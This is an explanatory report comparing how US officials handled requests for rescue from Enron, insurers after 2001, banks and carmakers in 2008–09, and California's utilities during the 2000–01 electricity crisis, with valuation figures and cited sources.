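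The current term runs until the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend the program to 2034 and to raise the smallest loss that can count as terrorism from $5 million to $10 million, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). On September 28 the Senate passed a different bill with the same end date, without a recorded vote. House leaders scheduled a vote on the Senate's version for December 8, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026). Insurers had pressed for early action because they were already negotiating policies that run past 2027.

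### What Enron had won, and what it asked for

Enron traded derivatives, contracts whose value depended on the future price of gas, electricity and other goods. In 1993, at the request of Enron and other companies, the federal commission that oversees derivatives exempted many energy derivatives from its rules. The commission's chairman, Wendy Gramm, left office the same month and soon joined Enron's board. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 then freed energy trades between large firms from most federal oversight, including trades on electronic platforms like Enron's. A year earlier, a group of senior financial regulators had recommended that Congress exempt financial derivatives but not those based on goods in limited supply.

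By late October 2001 Enron was short of cash, and investors doubted its accounts. It needed an investment-grade credit rating, which marks a borrower as fairly safe. Enron's president, Greg Whalley, later told Senate investigators that its business model did not exist below that grade, according to *Enron's Credit Rating* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 2003). Without that rating, trading partners would stop dealing with Enron, and some contracts would require it to hand over large amounts of cash.

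On October 29 the chairman, Kenneth Lay, told Commerce Secretary Don Evans that the rating agency Moody's was reviewing Enron, and said he would welcome any support. Evans thanked him for the call and did nothing. Lay also phoned Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill twice. O'Neill said that in one call Lay "asked me for nothing", though Lay mentioned the rating's importance to a planned merger with a rival, Dynegy. Fox News' *Bush Cabinet Members Say They Ruled Out Helping Enron* includes Evans's and O'Neill's accounts. Whalley was more direct. He phoned Peter Fisher, a Treasury under secretary, six to eight times and asked him to call the banks deciding whether to lend Enron more, according to a Treasury spokeswoman cited in HeraldNet's *Enron went to Bush officials for help*. Fisher made no such calls.

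The bankers then sought help on November 8, when Moody's was about to cut Enron's rating to junk, which would have ended the merger. Executives of Citigroup and J.P. Morgan Chase phoned William McDonough, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Robert Rubin, a former Treasury Secretary who had joined Citigroup, phoned Fisher. Rubin said it was probably a bad idea, but asked whether Fisher might contact the rating agencies. Fisher said no, and Rubin replied that this was probably the right decision. Enron reportedly owed Citigroup about $800 million (Fox News' *Treasury Rebuffed Enron's Pleas*).

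Moody's held off anyway, because J.P. Morgan Chase promised $250 million more and Dynegy gave up contract terms that would have let it walk away easily. On November 28 the rating fell to junk. Dynegy abandoned the merger, and Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2. The committee's staff found that the bankers' calls had broken no law and that no official had pressed Moody's. The staff had also concluded that the agencies should have cut the rating well before November 8. A call from the Treasury would therefore have helped prop up a rating that was already too high.

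Congress answered the scandal with rules for every company that sells shares to the public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 created a board to oversee auditors and barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their company's accounts and can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones. Managers must report each year on their company's controls against errors and fraud. The Enron scandal alone might not have been enough to get the act passed, since Congress finished it only after WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted to an even larger accounting fraud that summer. The act did not change the energy exemption, which Congress left largely intact until 2008.

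### Four explanations for the difference

Enron's executives had committed fraud, while the insurers had been hit by someone else's crime. That difference explains what happened afterwards, including the prosecutions and Sarbanes-Oxley, better than it explains the refusal. Enron admitted on November 8 that it had overstated its profits by about $600 million, which gave officials grounds to be wary, but they cited other reasons for staying out. Being at fault had not ruled out official help three years earlier, when the New York Fed organized a private rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had caused its own losses by trading with borrowed money.

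Urgency does not explain the different outcomes. Enron was weeks from collapse and got nothing, whereas the insurers waited more than a year and got a program. The delay probably did affect the program's terms. Congress wrote deductibles and recoupment into the insurers' law but not into the hurried airline grants.

The insurers also asked for help as a whole industry. If one insurer stops covering terrorism, its customers can go to another, but in 2002 few insurers offered that cover. Enron was a single firm, and its rivals could take over its trades. Single firms have sometimes been helped, though, as Chrysler was with loan guarantees.

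The explanation that best fits the officials' own accounts is the risk of wider damage. Fisher spoke to Whalley and to people on Wall Street, and concluded that a collapse would not spread and that share prices already reflected Enron's troubles. McDonough had reached a similar view. The bankers warned of chaos in the energy markets, but Citigroup's Michael Carpenter admitted that he based his warning on "common sense", not technical analysis. Energy markets kept working after the bankruptcy, which suggests that the officials were right.

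Enron's request was also awkward to grant because the company wanted officials to press private lenders and credit raters. The New York Fed had an unwritten policy against intervening in ratings. Enron had made $5.77 million in political donations since 1990, which would have made any favor look worse. But neither Fisher nor McDonough treated refusal as a fixed rule for failing companies. Senate staff asked both men what they would have done if they had expected the collapse to spread, and neither could say.

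## What did the banks and carmakers accept in exchange for rescue in 2008 and 2009?

Officials let Enron fail because they expected little damage beyond the company itself. Between March 2008 and July 2009, the government rescued banks, mortgage companies, a giant insurer and two carmakers because officials expected their collapse to do wider damage. Most banks got public money cheaply and kept their managers and shareholders, while the carmakers' shareholders lost their entire investment.

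### What they had fought

Buying assets with borrowed money, called leverage, increases banks' profits in good years and their losses in bad ones. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the five largest investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, as the firms had wanted. Critics later blamed that decision for the firms' heavy debts, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Congress's auditors found that some of the firms had been even more leveraged in 1998. Banks had also supported the 2000 law that exempted Enron's energy trades, because it kept most of their own derivatives away from regulators.

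Mortgage lenders fought state and federal bills against predatory lending (lending on abusive or deceptive terms). *Seven Questions about Political Influence and the Financial Crisis* cites a Wall Street Journal report that two of them, Ameriquest and Countrywide, spent millions of dollars on donations and lobbying against such bills between 2002 and 2006. National banks had less need to, because in 2004 their federal supervisor declared, without a vote in Congress, that state laws of this kind were preempted and did not apply to them.

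The carmakers' main dispute was with California, which passed a law in 2002 to limit greenhouse gases from cars. The state's rules would have cut these emissions by about 30 percent by the 2016 model year, and 13 other states copied them. Federal law lets only California set its own car emission standards, and only with a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency. California asked for one in 2005, and the agency refused in December 2007 (Congressional Research Service, 2009).

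Carmakers and their dealers also sued California, Vermont and Rhode Island. They argued that a car can emit less carbon dioxide only by burning less fuel, so the states were in effect setting fuel-economy standards, which only the federal government may do. Judges in Vermont and California rejected the argument in 2007. According to Hill Heat's *Obama Starts Process to Grant California Waiver; Auto Industry Cries Foul*, the industry side appealed the California ruling on October 30, 2008. Within three weeks, the heads of General Motors, Chrysler and Ford went to Washington to ask for money.

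### From Bear Stearns to the Treasury's shares

Bear Stearns, an investment bank with large mortgage holdings, ran out of cash in March 2008. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent $29 billion against some of its worst assets so that J.P. Morgan Chase would buy the firm. Bear's shareholders got $10 a share for stock that had peaked above $170 the year before, and its lenders lost nothing.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed nearly half of American home loans, had lobbied for years against a tougher regulator. On September 7, 2008, the government took control of both companies and replaced their chief executives. It promised each company up to $100 billion and took warrants to buy 79.9 percent of its common stock.

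A week later officials refused to put public money into Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, and it filed for bankruptcy on September 15. They have since said that the Federal Reserve could lend only against good collateral, which Lehman lacked. The economist Laurence Ball examined Lehman's finances for a 2018 book and concluded that it had enough collateral. The refusal may have been meant to persuade other firms that the state would let them fail, but the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG the next day.

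On September 16, 2008, the New York Fed offered up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities and could no longer meet its obligations. The interest rate was 8.5 percentage points above what banks charged one another, or more than 11 percent in all. The government also took 79.9 percent of the company and replaced its chief executive. AIG's board accepted that evening because the alternative was bankruptcy. A large shareholder later sued over the terms. In November the government cut the interest rate and bought $40 billion of AIG shares, and AIG used the money to repay part of the loan.

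Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the last two big independent investment banks, feared they would fail next. On September 21 the Federal Reserve approved their requests to become bank holding companies, which put them under its capital rules and the kind of supervision investment banks had long avoided. They accepted it because it gave them permanent access to the Fed's emergency lending, and investors trusted firms that had that access.

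The Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets, in a three-page proposal that would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. The House voted down a revised version on September 29, 2008. The law that passed on October 3 created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP. It required the Treasury to take warrants from the firms it helped, limited their executives' pay and set up a Congressional Oversight Panel to watch the spending.

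The Treasury soon dropped the plan to buy mortgage assets and bought shares in the banks instead. On October 13 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called in the heads of nine large banks and pressed all of them to sell. The shares were preferred stock, which normally has no vote and pays a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The dividend was 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that. The Treasury also received warrants to buy ordinary shares worth 15 percent of its investment, and a bank could halve the number of warrants by raising enough private capital. For three years banks also needed permission to raise their dividends.

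These terms imposed none of the regulation the banks had been fighting. Lawyers working for the Congressional Oversight Panel found nothing in the contracts that limited how the banks ran their business or required them to report how they used the money. The contracts also set no new limits on leverage, derivatives or mortgage lending.

One clause did let the Treasury rewrite the contracts on its own to fit any new federal law. Congress took advantage of this in February 2009, when it tightened pay limits for every firm that had taken TARP money. But banks could escape the conditions by raising money elsewhere and repaying the Treasury, and by June ten large banks had arranged to repay $68 billion, partly to avoid the pay limits.

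Citigroup could not leave the program so early. In November 2008 it received another $20 billion and a guarantee on $301 billion of loans and securities. Citigroup would bear the first $29 billion of losses on those assets and 10 percent of the rest. On a $100 billion loss, Citigroup would have borne $36.1 billion (29 + 0.1 × 71) and the government $63.9 billion.

### What the Treasury paid, and what Buffett paid

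Paulson called the share purchases an investment and said the Treasury's stock was worth about what it had cost. For the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Valuing Treasury's Acquisitions* (2009), the valuation firm Duff & Phelps tested that claim on the ten largest purchases of 2008. None of the securities traded publicly, so the firm estimated what similar ones would have sold for in the market just after each purchase was announced.

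| Purchase | Paid ($ billion) | Estimated value ($ billion) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | 25.0 | 23.2 | 7% |
| J.P. Morgan Chase | 25.0 | 20.6 | 18% |
| Goldman Sachs | 10.0 | 7.5 | 25% |
| Citigroup, October | 25.0 | 15.5 | 38% |
| Morgan Stanley | 10.0 | 5.8 | 42% |
| Citigroup, November | 20.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| AIG, November | 40.0 | 14.8 | 63% |

Across all its purchases that year, the Treasury paid $254 billion for securities worth about $176 billion. The valuers extrapolated about $15 billion of that $78 billion gap by applying the average shortfall at eight large banks to 311 smaller deals they had not examined.

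The shortfall was larger for weaker firms because the Treasury offered every bank in the main program the same terms, and modeled the later deals with Citigroup and AIG on them. A 5 percent dividend was close to a fair price for Wells Fargo and a large subsidy for Morgan Stanley. The Treasury may have had a good reason for offering uniform terms, since charging weak banks more would have shown investors which banks were weak. Banks could also buy the shares back at their original price, which protected the Treasury if things went badly but denied it much of the gain if they went well. That right accounted for nearly half of the shortfall in the main program.

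The investor Warren Buffett put $5 billion into Goldman Sachs three weeks before the Treasury put in $10 billion. His preferred stock paid 10 percent, so he earned $500 million a year, the same as the Treasury earned on twice the money. His warrants let him buy $5 billion of ordinary shares, while the Treasury's let it buy $1.5 billion. Goldman also had to pay him a 10 percent premium to buy back his preferred stock. By the valuers' method, Buffett got securities worth $110 for each $100 he invested, and the Treasury got securities worth $75.

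The comparison with private investors' deals is less damning than it looks. Buffett said at the time that he wouldn't have invested if he had not expected Congress to act, so the price he paid already reflected an expected public rescue. Duff & Phelps and the academics who oversaw its work warned against comparing the deals directly. The Panel's summary that private investors got at least their money's worth is also not quite right, because Mitsubishi received only $91 in value for each $100 of the $9 billion it invested in Morgan Stanley.

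A government can sensibly overpay if doing so prevents a larger loss. In *Paulson's gift*, Veronesi and Zingales (2010) tried to measure whether the rescue did this. They took the ten largest commercial banks and the three former investment banks, and compared the market value of their shares and debt just before and just after the October announcement, adjusting for overall market movements. The plan, which included a federal guarantee on new bank debt, raised the value of the shares and debt by $130 billion. It cost taxpayers between $21 billion and $44 billion, for a net benefit of $86 billion to $109 billion. They attribute the benefit to a lower chance of bankruptcy, and estimate that bankruptcy would have destroyed 22 percent of a bank's value.

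That result is fragile. In a first draft from December 2008, Veronesi and Zingales estimated the taxpayers' cost at $112 billion to $135 billion and concluded that the plan created no value in the banking sector. Their later estimate is $21 billion to $44 billion, so the result depends heavily on how one models the cost. European governments also announced bank rescues on the same weekend, which makes it hard to credit the whole rise to Paulson. The method also leaves out the benefit to everyone outside the banks and the moral hazard that the rescue created.

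Their finding about who gained is more robust, because it matches how the plan worked. The biggest winners were the bondholders of the three former investment banks and Citigroup. They had lent to risky firms at interest rates that reflected some chance of loss. The public capital removed most of that chance, and they gave up nothing in return.

The Treasury eventually collected about $275 billion on the roughly $245 billion it had put into banks. This is consistent with the Panel's figures, which measured what the shares were worth during the panic. A rescue can include a subsidy and still end in a surplus, as Chrysler's guarantees did.

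### Did lobbying buy risk, or a rescue?

If resistance to regulation helped to cause the crisis, we would expect the lenders that lobbied hardest to have made worse loans. Igan, Mishra and Tressel (*A Fistful of Dollars*, 2011) checked this by matching lenders' lobbying reports, which American law requires, with records of the lenders' mortgages. They separated lobbying on mortgage lending and securitization (selling loans on to investors as bonds) from lobbying on other subjects.

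Between 2000 and 2007, lenders that lobbied more on those issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, and both their lending and the share of loans they sold grew faster. In 2008, areas where these lenders had expanded faster had more borrowers behind on their payments. The lenders' stocks did worse than expected when Bear Stearns needed rescuing and when Lehman collapsed, and better than expected when the government announced the bailout. These lenders were also more likely to receive bailout money.

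This is good evidence that lobbying and risky lending went together, but much weaker evidence that one caused the other, because lenders choose whether to lobby. A firm that planned to grow through risky loans had more reason to lobby against a law restricting them. Its loans might have been just as bad without the lobbying, unless the laws it opposed would then have passed. The payment figures also cover whole areas, so the borrowers who fell behind may not have been the lobbying lenders' customers.

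The finding on bailouts is ambiguous in the same way. Lobbying may have secured favorable treatment, or riskier lenders may have needed more help. The share prices fit either explanation. These lenders' shares fell when a rival got into trouble, so investors evidently saw them as exposed, and an exposed firm gains most from a rescue whether or not it has political connections.

### Two bankruptcies and a new owner

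Congress had already rescued Chrysler once, in 1979. On December 10, 2008, the House voted to lend $14 billion to GM and Chrysler, but the bill failed in the Senate the next day. One opponent, quoted in the Congressional Record (2008), called the sum a first installment and cited a forecast that the total would reach $75 billion to $125 billion. He preferred a bankruptcy in which the government would finance the companies while a court reorganized them, and he named Zingales among the economists who favored this approach.

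President Bush then reversed his position and lent TARP money, $13.4 billion to GM and $4 billion to Chrysler, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ford said it did not need a loan right away. The Bush administration estimated that a collapse would cost 1.1 million jobs. The government charged interest at 3 percentage points above the interbank rate, and both companies had to sell their private aircraft and get approval for certain executives' bonuses. They also had to show by February that they could become profitable and repay the loans.

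President Obama's advisers rejected GM's and Chrysler's plans on March 30, 2009. GM had assumed that its market share would shrink by 0.3 percentage points a year, although it had been shrinking by 0.7 points a year for three decades. GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, left at the administration's request. The administration gave GM 60 days to produce a tougher plan and Chrysler 30 days to agree on a partnership with the Italian carmaker Fiat.

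Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on April 30, 2009. It owed $6.9 billion to lenders with first claim on nearly all its assets, and they received $2 billion, about 29 cents on the dollar. A trust that paid for retired workers' health care was owed $10.6 billion and had no such claim, but it received 55 percent of the new company and a promise of $4.6 billion. Fiat initially received 20 percent, and the American government received about 10 percent.

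Three Indiana pension funds among the lenders objected that the arrangement reversed the normal order of repayment. The courts let the sale proceed, and the bankruptcy judge found that the lenders' collateral was worth no more than they were getting. Defenders argue that a carmaker can't run without its workers, while its old lenders had already supplied their money. Buffett warned that such treatment would make people reluctant to lend. The Congressional Oversight Panel looked for an effect on credit markets and found little evidence either way.

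Four banks that had taken TARP money held about 70 percent of that Chrysler debt, and some other creditors claimed that the Treasury had used its position to make the banks accept the offer. Whether or not that was true, the bank rescue had given the government influence over lenders whose consent it later needed.

GM followed Chrysler into bankruptcy on June 1. The Treasury put in $49.5 billion altogether and received 61 percent of the new GM and the right to choose ten of its first directors. Canada and the province of Ontario held about 12 percent, the retirees' trust 17.5 percent and the old company's unsecured creditors 10 percent. The old company's shareholders got nothing. Workers gave up bonuses, cost-of-living raises and some health benefits, which their union estimated would save GM at least $1.2 billion a year. GM told about 1,300 dealers that they would close, and Chrysler dropped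 789.

The state lost money on the carmakers despite imposing harsh terms. Leaving aside $8.8 billion that GM owed as debt and preferred stock, the Treasury needed $40.7 billion from its GM shares to break even. The whole company would have had to be worth about $67 billion, more than the old GM's peak value of $57.2 billion in 2000. The Congressional Budget Office at one point expected taxpayers to lose $40 billion on the industry, according to Auto Remarketing's *Congressional Panel*. They eventually lost roughly $10 billion of the $80 billion or so that the Treasury spent on the two carmakers, their finance companies and their suppliers. The state made a surplus on the banks despite their softer terms, because the banks' businesses recovered and the carmakers had been worth much less to begin with.

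### Why the carmakers got harsher terms

The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The Use of TARP Funds in the Support and Reorganization* (2009) called the Treasury a "tough negotiator" with the carmakers, but noted that it gave money to banks without reviewing their business plans. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* describes the conditions of the 2008 bailouts in general as extremely favorable to the firms. That description is fair for most of the banks that sold shares to the Treasury, but wrong for the shareholders of Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and AIG.

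The terms depended partly on how badly each side needed a deal. GM and Chrysler had weeks of cash left, and nobody else would lend to them because credit markets were frozen. The Republican congressman Fred Upton, quoted by the Center for American Progress, said that only the federal government could have picked up the pieces. Most of the banks that sold shares in October 2008 seemed solvent, and Paulson needed the strong ones to take part so that the weak ones could do so without shame. Wells Fargo had good enough alternatives to refuse harsh terms, so Morgan Stanley did not face them either.

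AIG was as desperate as GM, and its shareholders lost almost four-fifths of their company. But the banks that had bought AIG's protection on their mortgage securities were paid in full, while Chrysler's lenders received 29 cents on the dollar. Desperation explains how the state treated the owners of AIG and GM, but its treatment of creditors depended on what officials thought would happen if creditors lost money. After Lehman collapsed, officials believed that losses for AIG's trading partners could bring down other banks.

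Officials could threaten a carmaker with bankruptcy because they had found a way for the company to survive it. Like an airline, a carmaker can keep running in bankruptcy if somebody finances it and customers still trust it. The Treasury paid for the reorganizations, offered up to $5 billion in guarantees to suppliers, and backed the warranties on new cars. Officials could not use the threat of bankruptcy against a big bank in 2008, and they had no other procedure for closing a large financial group in an orderly way. Congress created one in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

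By November 2008 Citigroup was in no position to bargain, and the new administration could have imposed the same terms on it that it was about to impose on GM. In early 2009 the government agreed to exchange its preferred stock for ordinary shares, which gave it about a third of the bank, but the chief executive, Vikram Pandit, kept his job and the creditors were paid in full. A month later the same officials removed GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, so the change of president doesn't explain the difference. Citigroup's size and its links to other banks gave it structural power that a carmaker supporting 1.1 million jobs did not have.

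Critics also suspected favoritism. Paulson had run Goldman Sachs, and Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan contrasted the reorganization of the carmakers with the "straightforward subsidization" of finance. Favoritism and fear of contagion would both lead to gentle treatment of banks, so we can't tell from the terms alone which motive explains them. The treatment of Lehman and Bear Stearns's shareholders counts against simple favoritism, since both firms were as much a part of Wall Street as Goldman.

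### The lawsuits and the "car deal"

An early draft of the December 2008 rescue bill barred any carmaker that took aid from pursuing or funding a challenge to state greenhouse-gas laws (reproduced in Emptywheel, *The Draft Plan*, 2008). Opponents said this would make the companies even less profitable. Democrats removed the clause within days to avoid a fight with the White House (Hotakainen, *Effort to limit air-quality lawsuits dropped from auto bill*, 2008). The Bush administration's loans required plans for "energy efficiency" but did not bar the lawsuits.

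The Obama administration did not use its ownership for this purpose either. Ron Bloom, a Treasury adviser on the rescue, testified that using GM to pursue wider policy would conflict with the aim of returning it to profit. It might also have breached the duties that a controlling shareholder owes to the company and, in some courts' view, to the other shareholders.

On May 19, 2009, with Chrysler in bankruptcy and GM two weeks away from it, executives from the ten largest carmakers joined President Obama as he announced the first national limits on greenhouse gases from cars. Average fuel economy would rise to about 35.5 miles per gallon by the 2016 model year, four years sooner than existing law required. The carmakers agreed to support the new rules and drop their lawsuits. California agreed to treat cars that met the national standard as meeting its own, and expected its long-delayed waiver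 in return.

Grist (2009) reported that Arnold Schwarzenegger, then California's governor, attributed the agreement to GM's and Chrysler's troubles, and that the White House politely dismissed this explanation. The companies' trade group said they had got what they always wanted, a single national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. A Sierra Club lawyer replied that GM and Chrysler engineers had testified in court that it was impossible to build cars that met California's rules.

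Freeman (2011), in *The Obama Administration's National Auto Policy*, attributes the policy to a combination of a new administration, an industry in crisis, a landmark Supreme Court decision, and exhaustion after thirty years of fighting over fuel economy. She describes how the carmakers and California put their promises in commitment letters, which bound them before the agencies had written the rules. Freeman, a law professor, worked on climate policy in the White House at the time, which gave her an unusually close view of the negotiations and some stake in their reputation.

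The carmakers' legal defeats would have weakened them even in a boom. In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Clean Air Act, which allowed any willing administration to set federal limits on emissions from cars. The carmakers had also lost in Vermont and California, and in November 2008 a judge in Rhode Island ruled that GM, Chrysler and their trade association could not bring the same challenge again. NRDC welcomed that ruling in *Automakers Get Third Strike in California Car Litigation* (2008). In January 2009 Obama told the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider California's request for a waiver. Without a deal, the carmakers faced the state rules they had spent years trying to stop.

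The best evidence that the rescue was not decisive is that eight of the ten companies that signed, including Toyota, Honda and Ford, owed the Treasury nothing for a rescue. Like GM, they had reason to prefer one standard to two, and the national rules, unlike the state rules, let them average their sales across the whole country. Talks had also begun in the administration's first days, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Emptywheel's *The Advantages and Pitfalls of Auto Bailouts* (2009), well before Wagoner's removal or either bankruptcy.

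The rescue probably still affected the timing and tone of the carmakers' agreement. Two of the companies that had sued could not easily keep suing a government that was funding their payrolls, and a divided industry is weaker in court. But the carmakers had been just as desperate in December, when the same rescue money was on offer, and Congress had failed to get the lawsuits dropped. By May the White House wanted the rules, and court rulings had made the alternative worse for the industry.

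The agencies issued the final national standards on April 1, 2010. Six days later the industry moved to dismiss its suits in Vermont and Rhode Island, according to Climate Case Chart's entry on *Lincoln Dodge, Inc. v. Sullivan*. By then GM and Chrysler had been out of bankruptcy for nine months.

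## What happened when electricity markets failed in California and Texas?

California's electricity market, in which Enron traded, broke down in the year before Enron collapsed. In January 2001 the state's two largest electricity companies ran out of money, and California began buying power for their customers. Texas had a shorter and far deadlier failure in February 2021. In both states the companies supplied something nobody could do without, which gave them a bargaining strength that Enron lacked.

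### A price freeze that the utilities wanted

Until the 1990s three private utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, generated and delivered most of California's electricity at prices approved by a state commission. In 1996 the state passed a law that opened power generation to competition. The vote was 39 to 0 in the Senate and 77 to 0 in the Assembly, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (1996). The utilities supported the law too. PG&E told its shareholders that it had "developed" the statute, as the California Public Utilities Commission later pointed out.

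The utilities' biggest worry was that competition would drive prices down and they would never recover the cost of their nuclear plants and expensive contracts. The law therefore froze retail prices near their 1996 level until the utilities had recovered these costs, or until March 2002 at the latest. Wholesale prices were widely expected to stay well below the frozen price, and the utilities would keep the difference.

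For two years they did. PG&E collected over $9 billion from this margin and related sources, and Edison over $7 billion. In 1998 campaigners put a measure on the ballot to cut rates by 20 percent and end the surcharges for nuclear plants. By mid-October the utilities and their parent companies had put $29 million into defeating it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utilities, Others Fight Rate-Cutting Measure* (1998), and voters rejected it. Between 1998 and September 2000 PG&E passed about $3.9 billion to its parent company, which spent most of it on dividends and share buybacks.

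The new system also left the utilities exposed, because they sold their gas-fired plants and had to replace that power in daily and hourly auctions. In 1999 they asked to sign longer contracts at fixed prices, and the commission first refused and then allowed very little. It isn't clear that they would have protected themselves if it had agreed. *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen, 2001) mentions accounts that the utilities were at first happy to buy in the auctions, where power was cheaper.

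### Buying at $400 and selling at $65

California's wholesale electricity prices began to climb in May 2000. The weather was hot, the rivers that feed the region's hydroelectric dams were low, natural gas was getting expensive, and the state had added almost no generating capacity in years. Sellers also took advantage of the shortage. *California's Electricity Crisis* (Joskow, 2001) attributes about a third of that summer's wholesale price to their market power, the ability to raise the price by holding back supply.

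By mid-December the utilities were paying almost $400 for a megawatt-hour, roughly two months' supply for a Californian household, but the freeze on retail rates let them charge only about $65 for it. By the end of the month they were losing about $50 million a day.

These figures overstate the damage somewhat. The utilities still owned nuclear and hydroelectric plants, and they sold the output into the auctions and then bought it back, so they received part of the high price themselves. Federal regulators noted that about $2 billion of the $4.6 billion in losses the utilities had reported by that autumn came from power they had generated.

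In September 2000 PG&E and Edison begged the state commission to lift the rate freeze they had supported. According to OC Weekly, Edison's chief executive had promised that the utilities would absorb any increase in the cost of power during the transition. The utilities asked for a 10 percent rate increase in November and a 30 percent increase in December, and Edison also sued the commissioners in federal court. Politicians had a recent reason to refuse, because San Diego's freeze had ended early and its customers' prices had roughly tripled that summer before the legislature hastily capped them again.

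The California Public Utilities Commission allowed a rate increase of one cent per kilowatt-hour in January 2001 and another of three cents in March. Together they added $40 per megawatt-hour, a small part of the gap. The commission's *Interim Opinion Regarding Proposed Rate Increases* (2001) argued that the emergency went beyond the utilities' finances, because suppliers would not sell to companies that couldn't pay. Blackouts on March 19 and 20 had happened partly because unpaid producers stopped supplying power.

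Insolvency thus strengthened the utilities' case, because Californians lost their electricity when PG&E stopped paying its suppliers. A company loses influence as it runs out of cash if its customers can postpone buying what it sells. On March 8, PG&E still held $2.5 billion while it was $3.3 billion behind on its bills, and the commission complained that it had not spent the money from the January rate increase on power.

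The commissioners required the utilities to spend the new money only on future power, help the state pursue refunds from power sellers, and report every month on their efforts. The commission left open the question of past losses.

### The state becomes the buyer

In January the state also acted to keep electricity flowing without first rescuing the utilities. Its Department of Water Resources, which had experience buying power for its pumps, began buying electricity for the utilities' customers. Legislators first gave it $400 million of public money, and on February 1 they authorized it to sell bonds that customers would repay. The department had spent $10.7 billion by the end of September, according to the California State Auditor (2001).

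The department also signed 57 long-term contracts, estimated to cost $42.6 billion over ten years. Governor Gray Davis wanted lower prices than the auctions offered, and generators needed an assured income to build new plants. But the sellers knew that the state's alternative was more blackouts. In June 2001 the auction price fell below what the state had agreed to pay. That December the state auditor warned that some of the contracts obliged the state to buy power even if it didn't need it (quoted in Wasserman 2001).

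Officials renegotiated 23 contracts in 2002. A consultant estimated the net saving to customers at $1.5 billion over twenty years, or $580 million in present value, according to a follow-up by the California State Auditor. The saving was small relative to the size of the commitments. The full overpayment is hard to calculate because the contracts may have helped lower the auction price by giving generators less reason to hold back supply. Joskow argues that the terms would have been much better if the state had let the utilities sign such contracts in 1999 or even in the summer of 2000.

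### Six months without a working price cap

California could not cap wholesale prices itself because that power belonged to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had to ensure that wholesale prices were "just and reasonable". Generators and traders urged FERC not to intervene, and in April 2001 Enron's Kenneth Lay gave Vice President Dick Cheney a memo opposing price caps.

| Date | What FERC did | What happened to prices |
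|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2000 | Found the prices unjust and unreasonable, and proposed a new cap | Rose again through November |
| December 8 | Lifted the existing cap of $250 per megawatt-hour | Peaked at $1,400 on December 14 |
| December 15 | Set a "soft" cap of $150, which sellers could exceed if they justified their costs | Stayed at around $400 for the rest of the month |
| April 26, 2001 | Tied bids to generating costs, but only during shortages in California | Stayed high until June |
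| June 18 | Extended the limits to all hours and all the western states | Were already falling |

The soft cap was easy to evade. A generator could sell its power to a trader at any price, and the trader could then report that price as its cost when it resold the power to California.

The Heritage Foundation's *Why Wholesale Price Caps on Electricity Won't Solve California's Energy Woes* made the serious argument that caps do nothing about a supply shortage, and that a cap in one state can worsen the shortage by sending power to neighboring states. This argument is stronger against the caps of 2000 than against the June plan, which also covered the neighboring states and let prices follow the cost of generation.

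Even so, the June plan probably did not end the crisis. Prices started to drop about two weeks before it took effect, as the weather stayed mild, Californians used less electricity, gas became cheaper and idle plants returned to service. Joskow credits the plan and close scrutiny with improving sellers' behavior that summer.

### PG&E chooses a judge

In February 2001 Davis proposed that the state buy the utilities' transmission lines, which would give the utilities cash to pay their debts and give the public an asset in return. On April 9 Edison signed a preliminary agreement to sell its lines for about $2.8 billion, more than twice their book value.

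PG&E filed for bankruptcy on April 6, the morning after Davis addressed the state on television about the crisis. It listed debts of $8.9 billion, according to Farmer and colleagues. Under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, the company kept control of its assets and kept operating under court supervision while it negotiated with its creditors. Its parent stayed out of the bankruptcy. Over the winter, the parent had placed legal barriers around its unregulated businesses to keep their assets out of any bankruptcy of the group, a step that PG&E Corporation (2001) described to investors as "ringfencing".

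PG&E's bankruptcy did not cause blackouts, because the state was already paying for much of the power. The Treasury would later pay for GM's reorganization in the same way.

The governor never got Edison's transmission lines, because his agreement with the company needed the legislature's approval and legislators spent the summer on rival bills without passing any. In October 2001 the state commission instead settled Edison's lawsuit. It let the company keep retail rates high enough to recover about $3.6 billion of past debts, and Edison agreed to pay no dividends on its common stock in the meantime. Edison avoided bankruptcy. PG&E's bankruptcy filing had probably helped it, because the commission had seen what could happen without a settlement.

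Under the alternative, the state would have lost some control over its largest utility. PG&E proposed a reorganization that would have moved its transmission lines and many of its power plants into new companies under federal regulation, where the state commission could not set their prices. The commission fought the plan for two years. In a 2003 settlement, PG&E dropped the plan and stayed under state regulation, and in return the commission let it collect a further $2.2 billion after tax from its customers. PG&E left bankruptcy in April 2004, paid its creditors in full and kept its shareholders. It filed for bankruptcy again in 2019 because of wildfires.

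PG&E's shareholders did much better in bankruptcy than United's or GM's because its customers could not switch to another utility, so regulators could raise the money for its creditors through electricity bills. The bankruptcy avoided a taxpayer bailout by leaving customers to pay.

### A warning that Texas left optional

Texas has kept its main electricity grid inside its own borders since the 1930s, largely to avoid federal regulation. The grid, run by ERCOT, serves about 90 percent of the state's demand. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission does not set the grid's prices, although federal reliability standards have applied since the 2000s.

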